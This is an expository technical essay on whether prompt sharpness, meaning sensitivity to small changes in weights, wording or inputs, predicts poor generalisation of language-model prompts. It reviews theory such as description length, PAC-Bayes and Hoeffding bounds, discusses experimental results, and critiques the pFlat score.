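# Prompt sharpness as a sign of brittle generalisation in language models

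## What sharpness means for a prompt

A prompt is text placed before an input to get a large language model to do a particular task, such as sorting comments or counting objects. Some prompts work on the few examples used to test them but fail on later inputs, which is called brittle generalisation. Sharpness is one proposed warning sign. A prompt is sharp if small changes to its wording or to the model's internal numbers change the model's behaviour a lot, and flat if they barely change it. Researchers had suspected since the 1990s that neural networks with sharp solutions do worse on new inputs, and Shen, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to prompts in *Flatness-Aware Prompt Selection Improves Accuracy and Sample Efficiency*.

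Sharpness might help to choose between prompts when their error rates in a search are tied and so don't show which will do better on new data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025), a paper from Google, describes an automatic search for prompts that would get the model Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognise hate speech in online comments. Two of the resulting prompts, "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" and "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)", had an error rate of 13.3% on the comments used in the search. On new comments, the first had an error rate of 14.9% and the second had an error rate of 10.4%.

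Ties like this are unsurprising. The search scored each prompt on at most 160 comments. With 160 comments, an error rate of 13.3% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so two prompts can tie even if their true error rates differ by several points. (Madras and colleagues did not measure sharpness, so their result illustrates the problem but is not evidence about the remedy.) The problem is worse with fewer examples. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tuned the prompts of a three-agent panel that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Two of the resulting sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 examples right, and the original prompts got 15. On 120 new examples, the two tuned sets scored 59.2% and 50.8%, and the original prompts scored 53.3%. One of the tuned sets was apparently worse than the original prompts, although repeated runs of the original prompts also differed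 by about 3.3 points.

Prompts that tie on score can still get different questions right. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) compared the answers to each question before and after automatic prompt optimisation. On 49 legal questions, one optimised prompt fixed eight of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and broke nine right ones, so the number of correct answers fell by only one.

### Loss and curvature

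A language model turns text into predictions by way of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a number for how wrong the outputs are on given examples, and lower is better. For a prompt $p$, a set $D$ of examples (each an input $x$ with its right answer $y$) and weights $\theta$, Shen and colleagues define the prompt loss as

$$L(p, D, \theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(p\circ x),\, y\big).$$

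Here $p\circ x$ is the prompt joined to the input, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\ell$ scores one answer. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the prompt loss is the error rate. A common alternative is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, which is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 0.69 if it is 0.5. With this alternative, two prompts can have the same error rate but different losses.

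Now let something vary, say the weights, and record the loss at every setting. The result is the loss landscape, and a minimum is a point in it from which every small step leads up or along the level. Take a single weight, and let $w$ be its distance from a minimum where the loss is zero. Close to that point the loss is roughly

$$\frac{h w^2}{2},$$

where $h$ is the curvature. If $h = 1$, a step of 0.1 away from the minimum costs 0.005. If $h = 100$, the same step costs 0.5, a hundred times as much. Both valleys have the same loss at the bottom, so nobody could tell them apart without taking the step. That is the attraction for someone facing two tied prompts: sharpness is a further fact about each of them, and the score does not contain it.

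With many weights, the Hessian replaces $h$. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

### Weights, wording and input

The prompt loss depends on three things, the weights, the prompt and the examples, and a researcher can disturb any of them.

To perturb the weights, one keeps the prompt exactly as it is and makes a small change to $\theta$, either at random or in whatever direction does the most harm. Shen and colleagues start from the harmful version, the highest loss that any change smaller than some radius $r$ can produce:

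$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|<r} L(p, D, \theta+\epsilon).$$

(Their practical score, pFlat, uses random noise instead.) This kind of test needs access to the weights, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through an interface.

Perturbing a prompt means changing its wording while leaving the model unchanged. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful counting assistant whose task is to count objects. A close variant calls it a supportive assistant whose job is to tally them. Their measure, textual sharpness, is based on the worst such paraphrase. It requires a prompt space, which is a set of possible prompts with a chosen definition of which ones are close to each other. Wan and colleagues mention defining closeness by the number of edits, by the distance between numerical representations of the meaning,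 or by membership of a family of rewrites, such as changes of style. Ordinary distance is a default for weights, but there is no obvious default for sentences, and prompts that are close in meaning may not be close inside the model. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) followed prompts with the same meaning through the layers of a small Llama model and found that their internal representations started very close together and moved steadily apart.

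Perturbing the input means changing the comment or question, for instance by adding a typing error, while the right answer stays the same. The model receives prompt and input as one string, so they differ only in how people use them, with the prompt staying the same from case to case while the input changes. The distinction still matters for what a test can show. Liu and Chu combined 12 prompt templates with 500 examples from each of several datasets, and found that the template typically had more influence than the question on the raw scores from which a model picks its next word. Their models were small (4 billion weights at most), but the finding is reason enough not to treat a test of reworded prompts as a test of changed inputs.

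A prompt could pass one of these tests and fail another. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, splits the sensitivity of a model's output into separate terms for its input and its weights. A small value of one does not mathematically imply a small value of the other. The claim that a prompt is sharp is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was changed and by how much.

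A person choosing a prompt wants to know how the loss changes when fresh examples replace $D$. Changing the weights or the wording leaves $D$ as it was, and changing the inputs slightly only tests examples close to those in $D$. All three tests are therefore proxies for the effect of fresh examples, and whether they are good ones is an empirical question.

### Loose and literal minima

Discussions of sharpness are full of "sharp minima", and for prompts the phrase has two uses that are easy to run together.

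The word "minimum" is loose when the weights are what varies. Training pushes weights towards a low point of the training loss. For a language model, that loss is mostly the error in predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, with further tuning afterwards. Nobody trained Gemini to minimise the loss of one particular hate-speech prompt on one particular set of comments, so its weights will generally sit on a slope of that loss.

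When the loss has a slope at the current weights, a small step can lower it as well as raise it. Suppose a step of $w$ changes the loss by $2w + w^2/2$, so that the slope is 2 and the curvature is 1. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.205, of which the slope accounts for 0.2. A step of the same size the other way lowers the loss by 0.195, which could not happen at a minimum. Shen and colleagues write that a high pFlat value indicates "a sharper minimum", but their formal definition of flatness is the size of the slope, which is zero at any minimum of a smooth loss. They measure sensitivity to changes in the weights. This may well be informative, but arguments about trained networks that rely on the weights being at a minimum do not automatically carry over. Shen and colleagues point out that pretraining has already set the weights by the time anyone writes a prompt, and they treat it as an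 open question whether the older findings apply.

Sharpness has a literal meaning when someone searches over prompts, keeping the model's weights fixed and varying the prompt to reduce the prompt loss. Wan and colleagues illustrate two outcomes of such a search. Their Prompt A is at a narrow minimum, where a slight paraphrase raises the loss, while Prompt B is at a wide one, where a similar paraphrase barely changes it. Because text is discrete, the loss has no derivative or Hessian with respect to the prompt's wording, but a minimum can still be defined as a prompt with no nearby prompt of lower loss.

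A search may not find the minimum. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the lowest-loss text prompt within a length limit is NP-hard, so no efficient method can work in every case unless P = NP. Practical searches stop at a prompt that seems good, and a prompt that somebody typed once and never revised is a minimum only by luck.

Sharpness is easiest to define for soft prompts, which consist of trained vectors instead of words. These prompts can vary continuously, so slope and curvature have their ordinary meanings. *SAMPLe* (2026) trains soft prompts for vision-language models while keeping the models' weights fixed. It argues that this kind of learning is especially prone to sharp minima because it trains so few values.

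### Three strengths of the claim

"Flat prompts generalise better" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest version, the equal-loss claim, is that when two prompts have equal loss on the examples at hand, the flatter one does better on new inputs. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts at the same height in the landscape, one on flatter ground. The condition of equal loss matters because good prompts may also tend to be flat. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, reports that prompts with higher average performance are also more stable under changes of style. If that is generally true, anyone who compares good prompts with bad ones will find that the flat ones do better on new inputs, even if flatness adds no information beyond the scores.

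The prediction claim, which is stronger, is that sharpness predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new examples and its error on the examples used to train or choose it. Such gaps are common. Across the 17 cases in which Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used to choose the prompt and by 5.2 points on held-out examples. Of the 12 prompts that improved accuracy on the examples used to choose them, three did worse than the original prompt on the held-out examples.

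A prompt with a smaller gap can still make more errors on new data. In the hate-speech experiment, a long prompt optimised only for accuracy went from 8.7% error in the search to 14.1% on new comments, a gap of 5.4 points. "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" had a gap of only 1.6 points but made slightly more errors on new comments (14.9%). A prompt that made the model guess at random would have no gap on average. Even a perfect predictor of the gap would therefore have to be combined with the loss to pick a prompt. Among prompts with equal loss, predicting the gap and picking the best prompt are the same task, and a predictor that still works there would also establish the equal-loss claim.

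There are other handles on the gap. Yu and colleagues proved an upper limit on it that depends on the length of the prompt and the number of examples. They count the share of examples on which the loss stays below a chosen threshold, and compare that share in the sample with the share in the whole population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every prompt of up to $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the two differ by at most

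$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)}+\sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $T$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N$ the number of examples. The formula is right about the direction: longer prompts need more examples. But for a ten-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, keeping the difference under ten points takes about 94,000 examples. With 160 the limit comes out above 100%, and so excludes nothing. It also gives the same answer for any two prompts of the same length. A measurement made on the individual prompt would be useful precisely because a general guarantee has so little to offer at this scale.

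The strongest claim is that making a prompt flatter, while changing nothing else that matters, causes the gap to shrink. Showing that sharpness predicts failure does not establish this, because the two could share a cause. Length is an obvious candidate. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how automatic optimisers often make prompts longer and fill them with rules that fit only a few of the training examples. Such a prompt might be sharp because it contains many details that a rewording can upset, and might fail on new inputs because its rules do not apply to them. Cutting the rules would then fix both problems, while making the model less sensitive to rewording would leave the bad rules in place. Choosing between two finished prompts does not require the causal claim, but searching for flat prompts or training a model to be flatter relies on it.

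### New inputs and new kinds of input

"New inputs" can mean more comments from the same websites, or comments in another style from somewhere else. In the first case the old and new examples come from the same source and differ only by chance, which is what Yu and colleagues assume in their proof. The second is distribution shift, a difference in kind between the inputs used to choose a prompt and those it meets later. Fu and colleagues define the gap under shift as

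$$\Delta(p; D') = L_{D'}(p) - L_{D_{\text{train}}}(p),$$

with $D'$ a different distribution from the one that supplied the training examples. They note that an optimised prompt may keep doing well on held-out examples from the old source while getting worse on harder or related tasks.

In their counting example, an instruction to list every item before giving the total helps with any input, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when tomatoes appear. If the training and held-out examples come from the same shopping lists, the tomato rule appears to work on both.

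To test prompts under shift, Fu and colleagues optimised them on puzzles with three objects and tested them on versions with five and seven, and did something similar with arithmetic problems. On the small model Phi-3.5-Mini, prompts from an existing optimiser, REVOLVE, did worse than a plain instruction to reason step by step on all six test sets. On five-object logic puzzles, for example, they scored 43.4%, compared with 57.0% for the plain instruction. But on Llama-3.1-8B, REVOLVE's prompts raised accuracy at tracking five shuffled objects from 58.8% to 76.0%. The optimiser had tried out its prompts on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, so some of the loss on Phi may come from the change of model and not from the harder puzzles.

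A prompt could be flat and still fail when the problems change. For example, a prompt might get a model to answer every arithmetic problem with the last number in the text, and be tested on examples where that number happens to be right. Rewording the prompt or adding a little noise to the weights might not change the model's answers. The prompt would then be flat by both tests, but it would fail on problems where the last number isn't the answer.

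## Why a fragile fit might fail on new inputs

A flat prompt can fail on new problems, as the last-number prompt does. Sharpness could still be a useful warning if sharp fits fail more often than flat ones, and there are several arguments that they do. Most of these arguments concern networks trained on the task in question. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and only adds text before the input, so some of the arguments don't apply to prompts.

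### A minimum that moves

In the usual explanation, training leaves a weight at the bottom of a valley in the training loss. New examples give a slightly different loss, whose valley has the same shape but is shifted by a distance $s$. At the trained weight, the loss on new examples is therefore $hs^2/2$ above its minimum, where $h$ is the valley's curvature. This increase is a hundred times as large in a sharp valley with $h = 100$ as in a flat one with $h = 1$.

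The picture depends on both valleys moving by the same distance, and there is no general reason why they should. Suppose that the new examples tilt the loss instead of sliding it sideways, so that it becomes $hw^2/2 - gw$, where $g$ is the size of the tilt. The new bottom is at $w = g/h$, which means that the bottom of a steep valley barely moves. The old weight, at $w = 0$, is now too high by

$$\frac{g^2}{2h}.$$

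With $g = 1$ the cost is 0.5 in the flat valley and 0.005 in the sharp one, so the flat solution does worse.

In classical statistics the curvature $h$ cancels out. Suppose the loss is the negative log probability of the right answer, and some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities. The chance tilt in a sample of $n$ examples then has an average square of about $h/n$, and the expected increase in loss for a single weight is $1/(2n)$ whatever the value of $h$. Large networks do not meet the conditions for this result. For one thing, most directions in their weights have hardly any curvature, as *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports from studies of trained networks. So the cancellation does not refute the picture of the two valleys, but it does show that the picture depends mostly on an extra premise about how far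 the minimum moves.

For prompts, the weights generally sit on a slope. In the earlier example, a step of 0.1 raised the loss by 0.205 in one direction and lowered it by 0.195 in the other. If new examples are equally likely to shift the loss landscape in either direction, the slope's effects cancel and the loss rises by 0.005 on average, entirely because of the curvature. A steep slope therefore makes a prompt's performance on new examples less certain, but not worse on average.

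### Fewer digits

*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) gave a different reason for preferring flat minima, which is that their weights can be written down with only a few digits. The weights at a sharp minimum need many digits because a small rounding error ruins the fit.

They made this precise by drawing a box around the weights. Each side of the box extends as far as the weights can move, in any combination, before the training error exceeds a tolerable level. If $\Delta w_i$ is half the width of the box for weight $i$, the number of bits (binary digits) needed for all the weights is

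$$B = \sum_i -\log_2 \Delta w_i.$$

Suppose we treat each weight separately and allow the loss to rise by 0.005. With curvature $h = 1$, the weight can move by 0.1 either way, so describing it takes 3.3 bits. With $h = 100$, it can move by only 0.01, so describing it takes 6.6 bits. In a network with 1,000 such weights, the sharp solution takes about 3,300 more bits to describe than the flat one.

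A counting argument links a network's description length to its performance on new inputs. $B$ bits can describe at most $2^B$ networks, so if $B$ is small there are few candidates, and it would be a coincidence if one of them fitted the training examples without capturing anything real. This version of Occam's razor is known as the minimum description length principle.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the idea on a task with noisy labels, where the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. They trained ten networks in the ordinary way on 200 examples, and ten more, with the same starting weights, by a method that also minimised $B$. The ordinary networks ended up 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and the flat ones at most 0.25 points above it. But the second method also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the experiment doesn't show whether the flat networks did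 better because they were flat or because they had fewer working units.

The theory also rests on assumptions that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stated. One of them, the "closeness assumption", is that every minimum of the training error lies near weights that would be probable if one could train on the whole task. The moving-minimum picture needs much the same premise, which is likely to fail under distribution shift. In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) relies on the same argument to fit models that combine a physical formula with a neural network, but warns that the benefit "cannot be automatically guaranteed for all problem settings".

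The argument has a more basic problem when applied to a prompt. Only the prompt's text can have overfitted the prompt's examples, because nobody chose the digits of the model's weights to fit them, and those digits are the same for every prompt under consideration. A sharp prompt may need the digits to be exact, but they gave nobody an opportunity to overfit.

### Noise that the weights can absorb

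A family of theorems called PAC-Bayes turns the intuition about precision into a guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a model that someone draws at random from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the training examples. One compares $Q$ with a prior distribution $P$ fixed before seeing the examples. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a version that David McAllester proved in 1999. With $n$ training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

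$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\text{new}}] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_{\text{train}}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$, and it is zero if the two are the same.

To bring in flatness, let $Q$ be the trained weights $w$ plus random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, and let $P$ be the same noise around some starting point $w_0$. Then

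$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

More noise makes this term smaller because the two clouds of weights overlap more. But noise also raises the training loss, and near a minimum the average rise is about $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A flat solution can take a lot of noise before the loss rises much.

For example, suppose that two solutions both lie at a distance of 10 from $w_0$, that there are 10,000 examples, and that $\delta = 0.05$. The sum of the eigenvalues is 0.02 for the flat solution and 2 for the sharp one. If a rise of 0.01 in the training loss is acceptable, the flat solution can take noise of $\sigma = 1$ and the sharp one only $\sigma = 0.1$. The square root comes to 0.057 for the flat solution and 0.50 for the sharp one. (One has to choose $\sigma$ in advance, or pay a small extra cost for trying several values.)

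Takeishi proved a related bound for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights instead of at the current weights. This bound uses the highest training loss within a given radius instead of the average over noise. It also has a complexity term that grows with the squared size of the network's weights and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Both results are upper limits. The sharp solution in the example could have a gap of 50 points or no gap at all, and the theorem allows it to do better than the flat one. The limit also covers the average noisy network, which may behave differently from the network without noise. Both the distance from $w_0$ and the tolerable $\sigma$ depend on the scale of the weights, which one can change in many networks without changing any output, as Huang and Deng point out.

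With a prompt, the weight term disappears. Pretraining fixed the weights before anyone looked at the prompt's examples, so the prior can validly be centred on them. Then $w = w_0$, and the KL divergence is zero at every level of noise, however small. A sharp prompt therefore gets the same guarantee as a flat one with the same training loss. The only remaining penalty is for the choice of the prompt itself.

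### A new prompt as a change of weights

There is another way to connect the weights with new inputs, because a change in what enters a layer can have exactly the same effect as a change in the layer's weights. Suppose that a layer multiplies an incoming vector $a$ by a matrix $W$, and that $a$ changes to $a+d$. To get the same result from the old vector, one needs to add some matrix $M$ to the weights so that

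$$(W+M)a = W(a+d), \quad\text{or}\quad Ma = Wd.$$

The matrix $M = W d\,a^{\mathsf T}/|a|^2$ does this, because multiplying it by $a$ gives $a^{\mathsf T}a = |a|^2$ in the numerator, which cancels the denominator. Hence

$$W(a+d) = \left(W + \frac{W d\,a^{\mathsf T}}{|a|^2}\right)a.$$

To check this, take $W = (2, 1)$, $a = (3, 4)$ and $d = (0.3, 0)$. The left side is $2\times3.3 + 1\times4 = 10.6$. On the right, $Wd = 0.6$ and $|a|^2 = 25$, so the weights change by $0.6\times(3,4)/25 = (0.072, 0.096)$, and $2.072\times3 + 1.096\times4 = 10.6$. Other changes would work too, such as adding 0.2 to the first weight, but this one is the smallest, with a length of 0.12. As a fraction of the weights' length, this smallest change is never larger than the input change as a fraction of the input's length. Here the weights change by 5.4% and the input by 6%.

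Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, applied this to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer that brings in information from the surrounding text and a feed-forward network that processes the result. The prompt can reach the feed-forward network only through the attention layer's output. Let $W$ be the first matrix of the feed-forward network, and let the attention output be $a$ without the prompt and $a+d$ with it. The formula above then gives a change to $W$ that replaces the prompt. This change has rank one, a very restricted form in which the matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

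Real blocks also have a connection that carries the attention output around the feed-forward network. To account for it, Dherin and colleagues add $d$ to a bias, a constant vector in the block's output. They prove by induction that one weight change and one bias change per block reproduce the prompt's effect on the whole stack. They also checked this numerically on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, comparing its normal run with a run that had no context but altered weights. The blocks' outputs differed by about $10^{-6}$. The check did not cover models trained on language, which *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), a paper that extends the formula to other positions in the text, lists as a subject for future analysis.

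If a rewording changes the attention output from $a$ to $a + d$, the same algebra expresses $d$ as an equivalent change to the weights and biases. So if the model's answer to a question stays the same under every weight and bias change up to a certain size, it must also stay the same under every rewording whose equivalent change is smaller than that. The same holds for small changes to the question. This is the best theoretical reason to think that a test on the weights can be informative about the wording or the input, and unlike the PAC-Bayes argument, it applies even if the weights were not trained on the task.

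But the equivalent weight change depends on the input, because the formula contains $a$, which differs between questions and even between tokens. In the numerical example, suppose a second input is $(4, -3)$. The same change $d$ would also raise its output by 0.6, but the weight change $(0.072, 0.096)$ has no effect on it, since $0.072\times4 - 0.096\times3 = 0$. A rewording therefore corresponds to a different weight change for each input, while a weight perturbation in a sharpness test is normally the same for all inputs.

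Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed weight change as a compromise across as many as 100 inputs. In a single-layer transformer trained on regression, fitting the change to more inputs brought it closer to the true effect of the context on unseen inputs. But this is an approximation in a small model, and they note that in general no single weight change can reproduce the effect of a context exactly.

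Average sensitivity to random noise is a particularly weak check on these changes. For example, if a prompt's loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the other 999,999, a step of length 0.1 along the curved direction raises the loss by 0.5. A random step of the same length raises it by only 0.0000005 on average, because almost none of the step lies in that direction. The prompt would look flat, even though some rewording might amount to a step in the curved direction. A search for the worst nearby weights would, in principle, find that direction.

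The changes must also be small for a local measure of sharpness to be relevant. Liu and Chu found that prompts with the same meaning drift apart from layer to layer, which gives some reason to doubt that $d$ stays small. An entirely new question is an even bigger change. The formula also describes only the model's output, whereas the loss depends on the right answer too, which may differ for the new question. Since the formula holds equally for an untrained network with random weights, it cannot by itself show whether a model has learned a rule that carries over to new cases.

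### Too few prompts to overfit

On a rival account sharpness hardly matters, because picking one of a few prompts gives too little opportunity to overfit. Suppose that someone writes a single prompt and tests it on $n$ examples from the same source as the later inputs. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With $m$ prompts, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $m$ times as large. Setting $m e^{-2nt^2} = \delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the prompts has a gap of at most

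$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 20 prompts and 95% confidence, both logarithms are $\ln 20$. The limit is then about 8 percentage points with 500 examples and 43 points with 16. Most of this is ordinary sampling error, since the formula gives 5.5 and 31 points for a single prompt chosen in advance. Choosing the best of 20 adds about 2 points with 500 examples and 13 with 16. The formula does not include sharpness, so the limit holds even if all 20 prompts are extremely sharp.

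The number $m$ must include every prompt the process could have produced, not just the ones somebody tried. If the examples influence how prompts are rewritten, as they do in automatic optimisation, $m$ can be very large. Akinwande and colleagues studied such a case with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. Their search built the texts one token at a time from a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, always keeping the token that gave the fewest errors.

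To get a useful limit for so many candidates, they gave up treating all prompts alike. The formula above in effect gives each of the 20 prompts an equal share of the permitted 5% risk. One can instead give a prompt $p$ a share $P(p)$, as long as one fixes the shares before seeing the examples, and then $\ln(1/P(p))$ replaces $\ln m$. Akinwande and colleagues let the language model LLaMA-7B set the shares, using the probability that it assigns to the text. A natural phrase is then cheap and a string of odd tokens is expensive. (This is PAC-Bayes again, with prompts in the place of weights, and it adds only a few small terms.)

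Their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes, show how much depends on the number of labels:

| Images used in the search | Error in the search | Error on new images | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full training set | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, full training set | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% |
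| CIFAR-100, 20 per class | 15.6% | 36.7% | 63.7% |

Akinwande and colleagues found that a greedy search through a huge space of prompts barely overfitted when it had plenty of images. When they flipped some of the labels at random, accuracy fell on the training images as well as on new ones. Prompts of that length apparently could not memorise the noise, whereas ordinary network training can. But prompts can still overfit. With 20 images per class, where the limit was loose, the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones grew from half a point to almost 12 points on CIFAR-10.

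These limits are valid only if CLIP's own training did not include the images, which outsiders cannot check because its training data is not public. They are also a poor way to rank different methods. With 20 images per class from CIFAR-10, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features had an upper limit on its error of 259%, far worse than the prompts' 63.4%, yet it misclassified only 3.8% of new images. A smaller upper limit therefore does not imply a smaller error, and this is equally true of limits that depend on flatness.

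Madras and colleagues applied the method to the hate-speech task, where they had only 150 to 300 examples. They raised the prior probability of relevant prompts by first telling the language model that the text to come was a prompt for detecting hate speech. This gave "Is this hate speech?" a probability of roughly one in 37 million, which is high for a sentence. The upper limit on that prompt's error was 46.8%, and its actual error on new comments was 11.2%. For the long prompt that they had optimised only for accuracy, the limit was 163%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The confidence intervals for the actual errors of all their prompts overlapped, so the experiment does not show that the more natural prompts did better.

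Flat wording would help in one part of this theory. Madras and colleagues proved a version of the bound for someone who picks at random from $k$ prompts instead of committing to one, which reduces the complexity term by $\ln k$. If a prompt has 100 paraphrases that are equally natural and work equally well, the reduction is $\ln 100$, or 4.6. For "Is this hate speech?", with 160 examples, 90% confidence and McAllester's formula, that would lower the permitted gap only slightly, from 29.0 to 26.4 points. This is the description-length argument applied to text, because a prompt that works in many wordings takes less information to specify. Madras and colleagues used $k = 1$ in their experiments, so nobody has yet seen whether the reduction corresponds to anything in practice.

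### Scarce labels and shifted inputs

The rival account is convincing for a short list of prompts and several hundred examples from the right source. It has much less force when a search can produce long prompts from few examples. Yu and colleagues proved that, for any number $N$ of examples, there are a transformer and a task on which a prompt of about

$$\frac{N(2-\ln\epsilon)}{\ln T}$$

tokens, with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, can fit almost any sample and still have a gap of at least $1-\epsilon$. With 16 examples and a vocabulary of 50,000, seven tokens are enough for a gap of 90 points. The transformer in the proof is an artificial one in which each possible sample has its own prompt that unlocks the answers to that sample and no others. Real models are presumably much better behaved, but the proof shows that a count of prompts and examples cannot by itself exclude severe overfitting.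 Some fact about the particular model and prompt has to do so, and sharpness is a candidate.

Having few labels also makes the observed error a poor guide to the error on new inputs, so another signal could add more. If the two errors can differ by at most 8 points, a sharpness score can at best distinguish between prompts within that narrow band. A limit of 43 points leaves much more room for the score to be useful. This doesn't establish that sharpness helps in practice, although Shen and colleagues did report an advantage for pFlat with few labels.

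The formula for 20 prompts does not apply under distribution shift, however many examples there are. If a fifth of the later inputs are of a kind absent from the test examples, the error rate can exceed the limit by up to 20 percentage points. Weight sharpness might give some warning if the new inputs differ only slightly from the old ones and keep the same answers, because the equivalence between inputs and weights applies there. For larger shifts, the content of the prompt may matter more.

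Fu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They describe how wasteful a prompt is by multiplying its length by the narrowness of its rules. Their optimiser, TextReg, discards feedback that would add a rule for a special case, and tells the model to shorten or generalise the prompt when an edit makes it longer or narrower. In their test of tracking seven shuffled objects, Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 76.6% with prompts from TextReg and 66.7% with prompts from TextGrad, an earlier optimiser. The comparison does not show whether greater flatness contributed to the difference.

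## Measuring how a prompted behaviour reacts to changes in the weights

Shen and colleagues were probably the first to measure how sharp a written prompt is by disturbing a model's weights. They wanted to pick the best prompt from a list when labelled examples are scarce. (*PTP* (2023), from the same year, also describes a way to smooth the loss landscape for prompts, but it concerns the training of soft prompts, and it perturbs the text or the vectors that represent it.)

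### From the worst case to a slope

They start from the worst-case loss within a radius $r$ of the model's weights. Finding the worst change to hundreds of millions of weights is hard, so they use a first-order approximation. After a small change $\epsilon$, the loss is about $L + \epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta L$, where the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists the slope of the loss in every weight. A step of length $r$ raises this the most if it points along the gradient, which gives

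$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|<r} L(p,D,\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(p,D,\theta) + r\,\|\nabla_\theta L(p,D,\theta)\|.$$

Shen and colleagues write $\alpha$ instead of $r$ and tune its value on labelled examples, so it no longer stands for a particular radius.

The gradient norm still requires labels and a gradient computation. To avoid both, they compare the model with a noisy copy of itself. For an input $x$, let

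$$g(\epsilon) = \ell\big(f_\theta(p\circ x),\, f_{\theta+\epsilon}(p\circ x)\big)$$

be the loss between the model's ordinary prediction and its prediction after random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ has changed its weights. If the noise changes the predictions a lot, the prompt is sharp. The prompt to choose is then the one with the lowest value of $L + \alpha\cdot\text{pFlat}$, where pFlat is a summary of $g$.

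An argument in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* supports leaving out the labels. By the chain rule, the slope of any loss is the slope of the model's output multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. If the output barely moves, no smooth loss computed from it can move much either. But the loss can stay the same when the output moves, since noise might shift probability from one wrong answer to another.

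Replacing the worst change with random noise is harder to justify, because a random step mostly misses the few directions that matter. In *5% > 100%* (2026), targeted perturbations gave better results than random ones in every setting, across two kinds of fine-tuning that train only a small number of values. Nobody has made the same comparison for scoring prompts.

### A formula that gives zero

The main definition of pFlat, as printed, is

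$$\text{pFlat} = \frac{1}{|D_X|}\sum_{x\in D_X}\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2}\big[g(\epsilon_1)-g(\epsilon_2)\big],$$

where $D_X$ is a set of inputs without labels, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ come from the same Gaussian distribution. This is zero for every prompt. Since both noises have the same distribution, $g$ has the same average for both, and the two averages cancel. With a handful of draws the result would be a random number near zero, which would rank the prompts at random.

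The appendix gives a different formula, the average magnitude of $g(\epsilon)$ for a single noise, and presents it as equal to the first, but the two aren't equal. Since $g$ is a single number that is never negative, its magnitude is $g$, and this formula's score is the average of $g$.

A score that is always zero could not have produced the correlations that Shen and colleagues report, so their experiments presumably used a magnitude, perhaps the average of $g$ or the average size of the difference between $g(\epsilon_1)$ and $g(\epsilon_2)$. Anyone reusing the score should check their released code for the formula that produced the results.

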